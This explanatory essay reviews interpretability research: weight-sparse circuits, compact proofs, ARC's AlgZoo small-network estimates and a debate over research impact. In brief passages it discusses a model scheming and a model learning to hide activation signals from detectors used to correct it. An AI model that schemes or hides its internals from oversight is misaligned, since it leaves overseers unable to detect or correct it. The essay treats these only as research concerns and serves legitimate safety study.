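The team also thinks large networks contain some clear structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also help performance. It attributes recent successes to the clear structure and thinks researchers have made little progress on the rest. A network trained on modular addition may have almost none of these messy rules, because one rule answers every question and the training method Nanda and colleagues used keeps shrinking the weights, which eventually removed what the network had memorised. A method could therefore work perfectly on such a network but fail on the messy rules in a language model, which are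 the hardest part to explain.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. He argues that some hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. He compares behavioural tests to print statements in a program, which each reveal a little, and full understanding to a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future models will probably be very different from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

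Gao also disputes that this kind of research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with ones simulated from their explanation and measure how much worse the network gets, or apply causal scrubbing. He says every current method scores zero on the strictest tests that people can think of. That leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but researchers have to be willing to publish less impressive-looking results on harder tests.

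Gao's main example is his team's work on *weight-sparse* models, which they train from scratch with most of the weights set to zero. Each part then connects to only a few others, so circuits should be easier to trace. The indirect-object circuit contains over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, which makes more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test a circuit, they replaced each part outside it with that part's average over all the training text. This is a harder test than Wang and colleagues' mean ablation, which averaged only over sentences much like those under study.

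Gao acknowledges that the test is still weaker than causal scrubbing, that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that the method can't scale to the largest models. More importantly, the team built its models to be understandable, whereas the indirect-object circuit came from a model that wasn't designed that way. The comparison therefore shows that a network can perform such behaviours with a simple circuit, but not that ordinary networks do. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the approach to existing models, perhaps starting with a narrow range of their behaviour, and he hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

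One reply questioned whether full understanding is possible even in principle, because a capable model takes in much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. Unlimited time to answer one question about the model doesn't help, because people would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else to be certain of the answer. The reply added that if the goal is only to give better answers than other methods do, it is unclear how this differs from the pragmatic approach.

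Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that if developers detect bad behaviour from a model's activations and use that signal to correct the model, they may teach it to hide the signal. Understanding the cause of the behaviour might let them fix the problem at its root instead. The commenter also thought that research that seems very limited now could still be promising if ten more years of effort or a lot of work by AI systems could make it succeed.

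### Turning an explanation into a proof

The first reply raises the question of what would count as full understanding, which small networks can help answer. One answer is to judge an explanation by what it lets people prove. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers that pick out the largest number in a list.

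The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 17 million runs. An explanation of how the network works can reduce the number of checks. Suppose the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. A program could then calculate from the weights how much attention each number attracts. For each possible largest number, it would check only the competing numbers that interfere most. If the network gets that case right, it will also get the easier ones right.

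The program returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy, as in the dispute over group multiplication. A better explanation makes the program faster or the guarantee stronger, so, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, the method rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.2 points, and the explanation approximates three steps, each with an error of up to 0.5. The errors may usually cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1.5, so it cannot guarantee the right answer. More layers add more such errors. Gross and colleagues' networks had only one layer and no MLPs, and even there the team could not shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy. The team also learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks work. They suggest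 that future work might give up guarantees and estimate what happens in typical cases.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It applies that idea to a collection of networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has mostly studied the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
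| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC treats an explanation as a way of estimating a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. For example, the smallest of the three networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, *x* and then *y*. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of this network by hand, in which one neuron finally holds max(0, *y* − *x*) and the other max(0, *x* − *y*). Whichever neuron is above zero shows which number is smaller.

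The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two output scores is always *px* − *qy*, where *p* and *q* are positive and take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, knowing which of *p* and *q* is larger is enough to show that every answer is right. In the other two, the network would be perfect only if *p* and *q* were equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This leaves a thin sliver of inputs on which the network is wrong, and its share of all inputs is

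1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. ARC needed only a handful of calculations, whereas random sampling would have taken tens of thousands to produce an equally good estimate.

One of ARC's two ways to score such an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is *A*, an estimate from *n* random inputs has an average squared error of *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*. For the 432-parameter network, 1,000 samples would typically give an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

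The other score, *surprise accounting*, is ARC's test for full understanding. It counts, in bits, the coincidences an explanation relies on, plus any surprise left in the result. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights adds one bit. For the smallest network, ARC checked 14 such facts about signs and sizes (14 bits) and which of *p* and *q* was larger in four regions (4 bits). It also checked that they were nearly equal in the other two regions (11 bits each, a 1-in-2,048 coincidence), which brings the total to 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no higher than the bits of selection training needed to find it, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

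Checking every region would not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and its estimate roughly matched the one from sampling.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC has a good description of five. Several of these track the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number. When the number left out is the largest, the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC hand-built a network that uses this idea throughout and gets 99% right, but it needs 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. So knowing a good algorithm for the task, even a better one than the network learned, was not enough to explain the network.

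ARC challenged others to match random sampling on this network with an estimate deduced from its weights. Readers soon found more structure in the network. One approximated the activity of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, and that the network behaves differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The second analysis came closer to what ARC wants because it broke the network's computation into simple linear steps, but much of it relied on patterns observed while running the network. Neither reader reported an estimate that matched sampling.

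ARC's work has an unusually direct connection to catastrophic risk. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. An estimate derived from the weights might reveal the risk, as ARC found an error rate of 1 in 13,000 without sampling. ARC lists estimating such low probabilities among its intended applications. It wants an algorithm that produces these estimates automatically, and says that its approach may not count as interpretability, since no person would need to understand the result.

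### Does research need a route to impact?

Google DeepMind's team would usually expect researchers to be able to say how their work would reduce risk if it succeeded. ARC can do this, but many people who study small networks can't. Richard Ngo, the safety researcher who raised the example of Newton and Darwin in the comments on Google DeepMind's essay, thinks this expectation is harmful. He argues that people who ask which work will have the most impact, or be useful within ten years, turn away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

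Ngo distinguishes engineering, which tries to make models safer with whatever works, from science, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wants more science, partly because people would know in advance that a scientific solution would work, whereas with engineering they would rely on luck. Mechanistic interpretability and *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, are about the only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him.

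Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thinks that several methods, including monitoring models' written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they had solved the problem. He gives every part of AI safety at least a 10% chance of making things worse, including the scientific parts, though he agrees those are less likely to do harm. He also wanted Ngo to say openly that his argument depends on doubting that incremental work reliably helps. Ngo replied that people should not have to count on getting lucky, but that he did not believe everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence.

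Ngo's argument is a good reason for some researchers to work without a planned application. It gives much less reason to study modular addition in particular, since it would apply equally to any question someone found interesting. Newton and Darwin are also examples that people remember because they succeeded. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous, so it isn't a reliable guide to what is safe.

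### From small models to large ones

Small networks are good for testing whether a standard of understanding can be met at all, because researchers can run them on every input, or on as many as they like, and check each number by hand. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a short list, so ARC argues that fully understanding its networks for this task is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. A language model might use a tidier method than the 432-parameter network does, but it would also contain much that is harder to explain. Until someone meets ARC's challenge, claims that researchers will soon fully understand models with billions of parameters have little support.

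A small network can also refute a general claim. "The Clock and the Pizza" shows that two similar networks with perfect scores on the same task can learn different algorithms, which refutes the natural assumption that they must have learned the same one. The size of the networks doesn't affect that conclusion.

Success on a small network is much weaker evidence about large ones. If changing the strength of attention is enough to switch a one-layer network from one algorithm to another, researchers have to check how a model with dozens of layers, trained on ordinary text, adds rather than assume it uses either algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a *diffusion model*, a type of network that generates images by removing noise. The model learned to add using pictures of numbers, and it too used repeating waves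 and trigonometric identities. The explanation therefore extends to a very different kind of network, but one that had also learned only modular addition.

A more demanding test would connect a small model directly to a large one. Gao suggests training "bridges" that translate between the activations of a weight-sparse model and those of an existing model on a narrow set of texts. Researchers could then use the small model's circuit to predict how an intervention would change the large model's output, and compare those predictions with ones from a linear probe or a steering vector. If the circuit predicted better, that would be good evidence that understanding the small model had taught them something about the large one.
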